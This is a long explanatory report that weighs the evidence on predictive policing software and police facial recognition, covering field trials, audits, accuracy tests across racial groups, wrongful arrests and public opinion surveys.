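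A map that officers ignore can bring little benefit or direct harm to the people living in the areas it marks, which is a problem for both narratives. The racial disparity would matter more in a department that followed its maps closely or used them to justify patrols it already wanted to make.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Researchers with no stake in the software found weaker results. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police had built their own forecasting model. For seven months in 2012, three districts, chosen at random from six, sent overtime patrols to blocks where the model estimated at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three sent overtime patrols to clusters of recent crimes, as usual. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the forecasts. The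 blocks the model marked changed little from month to month, and RAND called the predictions "not truly predictive".

Officers in the three forecast districts used similar maps in very different ways. Two of the districts shared a commander, who assigned two-officer cars and freed them from routine calls. These officers stopped people for breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously. They asked most of the people they stopped for information about burglaries, and searched those with serious records or warrants. In the first four months, property crime there fell 35 percent compared with the control districts. It rose again as the command put in fewer hours. In the third district, officers patrolled alone, kept answering calls and concentrated on truancy and drugs, and crime did not change significantly.

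The trial covered so few districts that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The National Institute of Justice, which had paid for the trial, accepted in its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) that it was hard to draw conclusions from the results. The agency had helped launch predictive policing at its 2009 symposium, so it had no obvious reason to play down a good result.

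It also paid for the Philadelphia trial. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested different ways for police to use forecasts. None of them had a financial interest in HunchLab, the software they used, although one was the deputy police commissioner responsible for patrols. They divided 20 police districts at random into four groups. In the first, officers heard at the start of their shift which boxes the software had flagged. In the second, a marked police car also patrolled the boxes for eight hours a day, and in the third an unmarked car did. The fourth carried on as usual without the forecasts.

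Over three months in 2015, districts with marked cars had 31 percent fewer property crimes in and around the boxes than the comparison districts. Chance could explain the gap, because the five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in the equivalent areas in that time. Neither the briefings nor the unmarked cars made a clear difference. In a later phase aimed at violent crime, the districts with marked cars had slightly more of it, but the numbers were again tiny.

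If the result was real, it came from visible police cars. The trial cannot show whether the forecast helped, because no district sent marked cars to boxes an analyst had chosen.

### Violent crime in Pittsburgh

In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) reported a clearer success. A private foundation funded the work, and the researchers built and selected the models they tested. For a year from November 2017, Pittsburgh police received a weekly list of 36 boxes covering 0.5 percent of the city. The researchers split each of the six police zones in half and alternated the halves each week, so the marked boxes in one half always had a comparison in the other.

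Police recorded 71 serious violent crimes in the boxes on their list, 25.3 percent fewer than the 95 in the boxes the researchers withheld from the list. The listed boxes also had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a difference of 39.7 percent. Officers patrolled each box for about 35 minutes a day on average. Across more than 24,000 patrols, they made four arrests during a patrol or in the half hour after it. Department policy was to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. Only foot patrols, not car patrols, had a significant effect.

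This is the best evidence for MacDonald's argument that patrols protect people in high-crime neighbourhoods, many of whom are not white. It does not show how those people felt about the patrols, and the paper recommends more research on relations between police and residents before cities expand such programmes.

The Pittsburgh results are weaker evidence for AI. The researchers compared ten forecasting models on past data from the city. For the small area that police can realistically patrol, the best model was a count of each box's violent crimes over the previous 12 months, which an analyst could do in a spreadsheet. Crimes fell by 24 in total, 19 of them in boxes chosen by that count. The other five were in boxes chosen by a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, which picked out short-lived flare-ups. The network spread patrols over 9 percent of the city in a year,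 compared with 1.8 percent for the simple count. That could reduce the burden on the most heavily patrolled streets, and may be a better argument for the software than accuracy.

### Lists of people

The evidence on person-based prediction comes from audits, journalism and one evaluation without random assignment, and it is much worse for the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reported that the city's police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The department had scored 313,513 people. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported that the inspector general found the scores depended too much on arrests. Someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour would get a score, but someone wounded in a shooting and never arrested would not, which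 is a serious fault in a program meant to identify likely victims. The department also did not train officers properly in what the scores meant, or update them between August 2016 and January 2019.

The *Chicago Sun-Times* found that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence. That figure alone does not prove bias. Most people shot in Chicago are also Black men, so an accurate list would be skewed too. The inspector general's findings are more damaging because they give reasons to doubt the list's accuracy. The inspector general also wrote that, by relying on arrests, the list "effectively punished individuals for criminal acts for which they had not been convicted".

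In 2016 Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood, the RAND researchers who had evaluated Shreveport, published a study of an early version of the list, which had 426 names. People on it were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police appear to have used the list more to find suspects than to protect potential victims. When the city closed the programme, the ACLU of Illinois cited a study showing that the databases were ineffective and said police "never should have used them at all".

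In Pasco County, Florida, deputies checked on people on the sheriff's list more than 12,500 times, according to a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, and many of the young people had only one or two previous arrests. A former deputy told the newspaper that the aim was to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue". Four residents sued, and in the 2024 settlement the sheriff's office admitted violating their constitutional rights. The county is mostly white, so looking only for racial bias would have missed much of what was wrong with the programme.

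### Compared with what?

The racial disparity in PredPol's boxes is a reason to drop the software only if whatever replaces it is fairer. "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes the general case that discrimination can be easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. An investigator who suspects that a sergeant sends patrols to Black streets out of prejudice can ask the sergeant, who may lie or may be unaware of the prejudice. The investigator cannot observe what the sergeant would have done if the residents had been white. With software, the investigator can change one input, run the program again and compare the results. The people who built the program also had to choose what it should predict and which records it should learn from, and investigators can examine those choices. If one of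 them was wrong, a programmer can change it for every patrol at once, whereas retraining a thousand officers is slow and may not work.

Three of the four had also worked on a study of bail decisions in New York. It estimated that an algorithm could have jailed about 42 percent fewer defendants than the judges did, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities.

The argument depends on the law requiring organisations to keep the data and design records and let investigators see them. Crime prediction has mostly failed to meet that condition. The Markup's reporters made more than 100 requests for records to 43 agencies, and only two agencies supplied everything they asked for. The reporters could analyse the predictions only because PredPol had left them unprotected. Even the Philadelphia researchers, who had the police department's full cooperation, could not find out how much weight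 HunchLab gave each variable. Its maker had sold it to the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter, and the log files were no longer available. An auditor would have wanted those files most, because HunchLab could draw on household income, rents and vacant housing, all of which can be proxies for race. Kleinberg and his co-authors could fairly answer that these cases show why their condition is needed.

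Finding a fault also does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. PredPol never adopted its founders' fairer version, and Chicago left its scores unchanged for more than two years.

Police software advises officers instead of replacing them, so investigators also need to audit how officers use it. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied what happened after Kentucky required judges in 2011 to consider risk scores when setting bail. Judges released slightly more people at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and racial disparities did not narrow. The New York estimate depended on the algorithm's decisions taking effect. An audit of Shreveport's maps would not have shown that officers in one command were questioning people about burglaries while officers in another were looking for truants.

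Abolitionists would object that the comparison includes only two ways of deciding where to send police. None of the four trials tested spending the money on something else.

### The end of PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. By then many customers had left, usually because they found the software unhelpful. The Markup contacted the agencies in its data, and 11 of the 13 that replied had stopped using it. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". A sergeant in West Springfield said the department did not need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew". Police in Decatur, Georgia, still liked it. Only Elgin's police expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities. Los Angeles police had cited their budget when they cancelled.

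In 2023 reporters compared 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield with crimes that people later reported. Fewer than 100 matched. A low match rate is expected, because a forecast for one block and one shift will nearly always miss. In the Los Angeles trial, on the days when officers used the software's maps, fewer than one box in a hundred contained a target crime, which was still about twice the analysts' rate. The Plainfield figure does show that a single box gave an officer very little information about the people in it.

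Geolitica closed at the end of that year. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took on its customers, its engineers and some of its technology. The programs from the Los Angeles and Philadelphia trials therefore ended up with the same company, which sells patrol-planning software alongside its gunshot detectors. The "real-time intelligence" packages that had largely replaced stand-alone forecasts by 2026 are harder to test than PredPol was. The Los Angeles researchers could compare PredPol's boxes with ones drawn by an analyst, but a package may combine gunshot alerts, number plates and past crimes, and an officer who acts on it may not know which of these was the reason for going to a particular street.

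## Does facial recognition fail some races more, and would equal accuracy end the dispute?

Researchers can check a crime forecast only against police records, which may be skewed. Facial recognition is easier to test, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. Testers have found large racial gaps in some systems and almost none in others, so a lot depends on which software a police force buys and how the force sets it up.

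### The early tests

The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The software had to classify each face as male or female. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. These figures measure errors in guessing a person's sex, not in matching faces, though people often quote them as error rates for police searches.

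The study helped push the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to look for racial differences in matching, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Algorithms developed in Asia did not show such a large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photographs matter a good deal. Black women were the group most often falsely matched in searches of a whole database, the kind police run. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* noted that NIST also found significant improvement and urged caution about conclusions from earlier studies.

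The Security Industry Association, a trade body, used the same results to defend facial recognition. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed out that the most accurate systems had "undetectable" differences between groups, and said this called claims of inherent bias into question. That is a good argument against the view that every such system must make more errors for some races, but it doesn't help people whose police force bought a worse one.

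British police forces search the national database of custody photographs with a program that Cognitec released in 2020. By the end of 2025 Cognitec had updated it several times, and NIST had recorded improvements, but the police were still using the old version.

### How the match threshold works

The Home Office commissioned a test of that version, and the results came out in December 2025. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. They then searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the database included a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so the correct result was no match.

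These are the results at five settings of the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach:

| Threshold | People in the database whom the software found | Searches for absent people that returned a wrong face | Same, Asian volunteers | Same, Black volunteers | Same, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
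| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more people in every hundred. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds less than one more per hundred, and at that setting a third of searches for people who aren't in the database return an innocent person.

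The racial gap also depends on the setting. At 0.80 the software returned a wrong face in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for white women. At 0.90 it returned no false matches but missed more people, finding 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white ones and 87 percent of Black ones. A strict setting therefore protects innocent Black people but makes Black offenders harder to find, which their victims may object to.

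A false match usually harms someone whose custody photograph resembles the suspect in the shop camera's picture. That person tends to be of the same race and sex as the suspect, because the software mostly returns similar faces.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test said the problem was confined to "a limited set of circumstances". It also said that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches 99 percent only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap is large.

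Police had known about a fairer setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep the biased version after complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. Their complaint was accurate, as the table shows, and a detective with an unsolved robbery understandably wants more names. Neither narrative describes what happened very well. The neutral-tool narrative rules out the software having a bias of its own, which it did. The police could have removed most of that bias by changing one number but chose not to, and the inherent-racism narrative rules out such a fix.

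The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. In a statement from their association, the APCC, the elected commissioners who oversee police forces complained of a "concerning in-built bias". They knew of no one the bias had harmed, but said this was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT.

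### The replacement that is "without bias"

Idemia makes the search algorithm that the Home Office called "without bias" in November 2026. The published test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), used the same volunteers and the same kinds of photograph. Idemia's algorithm scores similarity on a different scale, running into the thousands. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, it found the right person in all 3,513 searches where there was a match to find and returned nobody in the other 3,914, so there was no racial gap in its errors.

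The improvement also holds outside that range. At a looser setting, where 2 percent of searches for people not in the database returned a wrong face, the rate was 2.4 percent for Black volunteers and 1.5 percent for white volunteers, a difference small enough to be chance. At a similar overall error rate, the old software's rates were 5.5 percent for Black volunteers and 0.04 percent for white volunteers. At a very strict setting, the new software still found only 90.2 percent of Black women, compared with 95.3 percent of Black men.

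The test does not fully support the phrase "without bias", however. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and software that makes no mistakes with 60 people could still have an error rate as high as one in 20 in the wider group. The laboratory described the photographs as generally good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas detectives often have a blurred still from a ceiling camera. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that accuracy "falls off sharply" when photographs are not taken under ideal conditions.

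The size of the database matters too. The test used 180,000 photographs, while the police database holds about 19 million, roughly a hundred times as many. A larger database is more likely to include a stranger who looks like the suspect. The laboratory's rule of thumb for live cameras is that, while false matches are rare, they rise in proportion to the size of the list. If the Idemia software wrongly matched one search in 10,000 at the tested size, the testers would probably have seen no errors in 3,914 searches. By that rule, the rate against 19 million photographs would be around one in 100.

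The laboratory said that it did not test what officers do with the results. The Home Office had not yet fixed the operating settings when the test was published. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test used more careful wording, "settings at which there is no significant demographic variation", which describes the evidence well. By the following November, the wording no longer included "settings".

### Cameras that recognised Black people better

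A study in Essex, a county east of London, found the opposite racial difference. Criminologists from the University of Cambridge tested the police's live facial recognition cameras on 188 actors. The system found about half of those on the watchlist and rarely flagged anyone who was not on it, but it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants correctly than other participants. Essex Police paused the cameras, which Wilding and Booth reported under the headline *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

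Innocent Black people were no more likely to be stopped, but Matt Bland, one of the criminologists, told Computer Weekly that an offender walking past the Essex cameras had a greater chance of being identified "if you're black". Jorgensen and colleagues described this as a disparate impact on Black people on the watchlist, together with a failure to find wanted people of other races. This is a problem even without a racial gap in false stops, because two men wanted for the same robbery should run the same risk of arrest, whatever their race.

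Essex Police had a second test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Testers replayed video from 2022 of volunteers walking past cameras in central London on sunny days. At a threshold of 55 on its own scale, the software recognised 89 percent of people on the watchlist. Black men were again the easiest to recognise, at 94 percent, and white men the hardest, at 86 percent, but the laboratory could not rule out chance because there were so few volunteers. The difference between locations was slightly larger, with 93 percent recognised on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84 percent on another in Oxford Street.

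Longer watchlists produced more false alerts. The software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the list, and about one in 57,000 with 1,800. The laboratory judged the system fair at a setting of 55 but unfair at 50 with the longer list, because the group with the most false alerts had more than one per 1,000 people, the limit in national police guidance.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force then chose its setting. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 except in an emergency, because of false alerts, and against going above 55, because the cameras would miss dangerous people. The force chose 55. Lowering the setting to 51 would have found 1.7 percent more wanted people but caused 0.23 percent more false alarms, and Taylor doubted that this was worth it. The force says that its setting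 has "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes", which fairly describes the laboratory's test but plays down the Cambridge one. An independent committee that advises public services in Essex on data ethics had told the force not to favour either test.

### Equal accuracy and unequal burden

Suppose that live cameras scan 100,000 faces and wrongly flag one person in every 10,000, whatever their race. Officers get ten false alerts. If the police put the cameras where half of the passers-by are Black, five of the ten people stopped by mistake will be Black, on average. Where 13 percent are Black, the average is 1.3. The software is equally accurate in both places, and a Black passer-by runs the same risk of one in 10,000, so the difference comes only from where the police put the cameras.

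The risk of a false alert grows with repeated scans. Over a year, someone who passes the cameras once has a one in 10,000 chance of one, but someone who passes them every week on the way to work has about a one in 190 chance. If police send the vans mainly to poor districts where many Black people live, the burden will fall on them however good the software is. A police chief could reply that residents of those districts are also the most likely to be victims of crime, as PredPol's chief executive said of patrols.

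Even software that recognised every face perfectly would find too many Black people if officers have put too many on the watchlist for minor offences. Essex Police fills its watchlists from crime data and intelligence but does not routinely record the race of the people on them, so it cannot routinely check for this.

The National Physical Laboratory found a similar effect in database searches. When it searched with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces at a threshold of 0.70, Black people made up 49 percent of the wrong faces ranked first. When it weighted the searches to match national arrest figures, their share fell to 25 percent. The old software was still unfair to them, because they were about 10 percent of the arrests in that calculation. But their share had roughly halved without any change to the algorithm, and the laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search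 for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

Police also use handheld facial recognition, where an officer photographs someone in the street to check who they are. The Metropolitan Police began a trial with 100 officers in November 2026. In South Wales, Black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those scanned but 7 percent of the population, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology. No test of the software could have revealed this disparity, because officers chose whose face to scan. The figures do not account for whom officers had good reason to identify, or who was in the streets where they worked.

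Equal accuracy should satisfy critics who object that the software wrongly flags Black people more often. It would not satisfy those who object to who is on the watchlist, where the cameras go, or scanning crowds at all. When Essex Police paused its cameras, Big Brother Watch (2026) complained of bias and inaccuracy, but also said that live facial recognition as mass surveillance "has no place in a democracy like Britain".

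### Arrests of the wrong person

The first widely known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in the United States was of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. A thief stole designer watches from a shop in 2018, and the software matched a still from the shop's camera to Williams's driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police arrested him in 2020, and officers told him the arrest was based solely on a facial recognition line-up, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

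In August 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, was the sixth person to report being falsely accused because of facial recognition. All six were Black. By June 2026 the number of American wrongful arrests linked to the technology was "over a dozen", according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because no national record shows how many searches American police run or whose faces they search for. The skew could come from the software, from police searching for Black suspects more often, or from officers being more willing to believe a match when the suspect was Black.

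One recent case shows how much can go wrong after a facial recognition search. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars, and the software had suggested Lipps. She had never been to North Dakota. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer, and was released on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced bank records showing where she had been. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog. Her lawsuit, filed in September 2026, alleges that the detective who ran the search knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman on the video, and that the photograph he used came from the fake ID.

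Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit says that police ran poor-quality images through facial recognition software, which rated him a "93% match". ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that Dillon argued with an officer for 20 minutes, but the officer insisted that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but clearing his record took nearly a year.

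In the third case, the courts have begun to limit arrests based on face recognition. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". American police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning good reason to believe that the person committed the crime, and under this ruling a match alone does not provide it.

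Meredith also refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke already clearly established law. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have followed if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

The decision is an early one, and other courts do not have to follow it. It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. If a witness picks the software's suggestion from six photographs, that may be weak corroboration, because the software chose that face for looking like the culprit and an honest witness could easily pick it for the same reason. This is more or less what happened to Williams.

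### What human review can catch

The British government relies on officers to catch such mistakes. In its account of the database test, the Home Office says that operators and investigators always seek other evidence before acting on a match, and that these safeguards had always been in place.

It also asked the police inspectorate to check, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s report. Some did not always make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the result so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Users had uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. So the safeguard existed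 and most officers may well have followed it, but the ministry was wrong to say "always".

Even careful officers find it hard to check the software's matches, because the software has already removed everyone who looks different. In 2015 the psychologist David White and his colleagues gave people lists of faces that a passport office's software had picked out as similar to an applicant. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, so training can help, but it has to be much more than a short course.

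Officers can also misunderstand the score. A "93% match" sounds like a 93 percent chance of guilt, but it measures how alike two faces are, and in a database of millions of photographs several strangers may score that high. The chance that a match is right also depends on how often the suspect is in the database. If half of the suspects police search for were in it, the laboratory's figures for the old British software at a threshold of 0.80 imply that about one in 11 matches for Black women would be wrong, compared with one in 2,500 for white people. An officer who had learned from experience that matches were nearly always right could reasonably rely on that for white suspects, but would be dangerously overconfident about matches for Black women.

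Written rules did not prevent the American arrests either. Florence's policy already said that a match was only a lead. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's system told ABC News that its training was clear, that results are "never 'matches'", and that liability lay "solely" with the officer who made the arrest. This is a clear example of the neutral-tool narrative, and the office may be right about the law. But if officers in different states keep making the same mistake, it is hard to blame each case on one careless officer. Dillon's lawsuit also blames the agencies for weak safeguards.

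Human review is more likely to catch a mistake in live facial recognition because the officer can ask the person for identification, so most false alerts should end in a short, unpleasant conversation. Lipps, however, was more than 1,200 miles away, and the people who arrested her had a warrant but no photograph to compare with her face.

### What the Croydon pilot can show

The Home Office's main evidence that the cameras are worth using comes from the Croydon trial, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Besides the 173 arrests, the Home Office reported 10.5 percent less crime in the area than a year earlier, and 21 percent fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls.

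The arrests, which included people wanted for rape and kidnap, are a real result, though some of those people might have been arrested soon anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras worked. Crime may have been falling across London. The police may have chosen Croydon after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one whatever anyone does. Extra officers came with the cameras to respond to the alerts, and as the Philadelphia trial suggested, visible police may reduce crime without any software. Offenders may also have moved to the next high street. To separate these explanations, police would need to compare Croydon with similar areas over the same months, including one with the extra officers but no cameras, and ideally choose at random which area got the cameras.

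A trial on London's railways gave a very different result. Police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, slightly more than in Croydon, but made no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The cameras still did extremely well by the usual measure of accuracy, with one false match.

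## What does the public think, and does the framing change it?

Most people in England and Wales support police use of facial recognition. The most detailed evidence is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over. Researchers drew them at random from a panel in January 2025 and added extra people from ethnic minorities. Of those surveyed, 64 percent were in favour and 11 percent against, but only 14 percent were strongly in favour.

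The survey also listed possible benefits and concerns and let people choose as many as they liked. The most common worry, at 68 percent, was that someone might misuse or hack the system. Almost half worried about false identification, and 20 percent worried that the technology could be biased, while 32 percent thought the technology was more accurate or reliable than police officers. Those last two answers are the closest the survey came to the two narratives, and at least 48 percent of people chose neither. Those who chose one may have held a much milder view than campaigners or vendors do.

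Only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition. The survey also took place 11 months before the government published the test showing that its database software returned wrong faces far more often for Black women, so concern about bias might well have been higher afterwards.

White respondents were significantly more likely than others to support the technology. Black respondents were significantly more likely to oppose it and had heard more about it. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid an area where live cameras were in use. The survey included only 207 Black people, so any percentage for them could be off by about seven points either way. The Home Office also cautions that other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

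Trust in the police made a bigger difference. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81 percent supported facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of those with no trust in them. Many people are probably judging the police more than the software. That fits the abolitionist argument that a tool is only as fair as the institution using it, but even in the most distrustful group, only 39 percent opposed facial recognition.

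A survey of this kind cannot explain why people hold their views, so the Home Office planned separate discussions with under-represented groups who might not answer an ordinary public consultation. It published a report on these discussions and cited it in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which concluded that there was public support for a specific law. But people can support a law either to restrict the cameras or to let officers use them with confidence, and the government acknowledged differing views about what it should contain.

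### Changing the question

People's answers depend a good deal on the details in the question. In the Home Office survey, 59 percent thought it always or usually acceptable for police to look for suspects with live cameras. The figure rose to 79 percent when the question was about a high-crime area and fell to 36 percent when it was about a low-crime area. Most people would accept the cameras at airports, but only 37 percent would accept them on residential streets.

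Many of the firmest opponents also changed their answer. Of the 306 people who said police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects, 54 percent accepted it for murder and 52 percent for terrorism when shown a list of crimes. Only 30 percent still rejected it for every offence. Some may have thought the first question was about routine use, and others may have found it hard to refuse once murder was mentioned. Either way, a pollster who asks about murderers will find more support than one who asks about cameras in general.

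Respondents who prefer cameras in high-crime areas may not have considered that, if those areas also have many Black residents, the cameras will scan Black people more often. People can support a policy with a disparate impact without having any view about race.

Organisations that commission polls also choose what to emphasise. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a poll with the *Daily Mail*, found 64 percent in favour of 40 new camera vans and 17 percent against. Respondents were told that the vans would scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas "to identify wanted criminals", but were not told of any risks. Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) reported polling commissioned by the campaign group and stressed public unease about police facial recognition. Both accounts can be true, because the same person may want a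 rapist caught and dislike being scanned on the way to work.

Awareness seems to have risen. Ipsos' *Policing White Paper* (2026), a set of tables from February, used the same opening question as the Home Office survey. In the *Daily Mail* poll, 52 percent of people had heard a great deal or a fair amount. The two surveys recruited people differently, so awareness may not really have doubled.

Public trust has not grown with familiarity. The University of Reading asked the same questions in 2020 and 2026. Support for using facial recognition in criminal investigations went from 90 to 89 percent, but the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63 to about 55 percent. *Focus groups on policing and technology* (Police Foundation, June 2026) found something similar among 36 Londoners. They were often frustrated with everyday policing, but most wanted the police to succeed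 and to use more technology, with conditions.

### American opinion

American surveys show larger divisions by race and party. In June 2019, the Pew Research Center asked 4,272 adults whether they trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly. Overall, 56 percent did, with 61 percent of white adults and 43 percent of Black adults saying so. About two-thirds of Republicans did, compared with about half of Democrats.

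Pew also came closer than the British surveys to asking about the neutral-tool narrative itself. In *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), it asked Americans to choose between two statements, and 58 percent said that computer programs will always reflect some human bias, while 40 percent said that programs can make decisions without it. This was months before Ocasio-Cortez and Saavedra argued about the question. People who believe that some bias always remains need not support a ban, just as they can believe that judges have some bias and still want courts.

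In a later Pew survey, in November 2021, 46 percent of respondents thought that widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. About two-thirds expected police to use it to watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than others. At least one respondent in ten must therefore have expected unequal surveillance and still thought the technology would be good for society. They may have thought that those neighbourhoods needed more protection or that the benefits outweighed the unfairness, or they may not have minded the unfairness.

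In Pew's June 2025 survey, about six in ten Americans said AI should play at least a small role in identifying suspects. The question did not mention facial recognition, race or mistaken arrests, so it measures general openness to the idea more than views on any system police use.

### Who gets the blame

Experiments that show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story can separate the effect of the framing from the views people already had, which is hard to do with surveys.

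*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes eight studies about hiring that discriminated by sex. Some participants read that a person had made the decisions, and others that an algorithm had. People were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers' explanation was that people did not think an algorithm was prejudiced in the way a manager might be. Companies also earned less praise when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced inequality.

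The finding that people blame a program less than a person for the same bias fits John McWhorter's view that machines cannot be racists. If it carries over to policing, a force that moves a biased decision from a sergeant to a program could face less anger for the same result. But the studies were about sex discrimination in employment, and people may react differently when the decision ends in an arrest.

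Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found a related effect for racial as well as gender disparities. People were less likely to see an unequal result as biased if an algorithm had produced it, because they assumed that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone. PredPol makes the same argument when it says its calculation leaves out race, but participants reached it on their own. Members of groups that commonly face discrimination also made this assumption, which left participants less willing to act against potentially discriminatory results.

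*Artificial Fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2023) described police decisions to people and varied whether an officer or an algorithm had made them. People rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair and less appropriate. This is compatible with the other two teams' findings because those teams showed people an unequal result and asked how bad it was, whereas Hobson and colleagues asked whether a police decision was fair. People can dislike being judged by a machine without thinking it is bigoted. Reading about a successful use of the algorithm was linked to more support for police algorithms in general, so the success stories that police forces publicise may well increase support.

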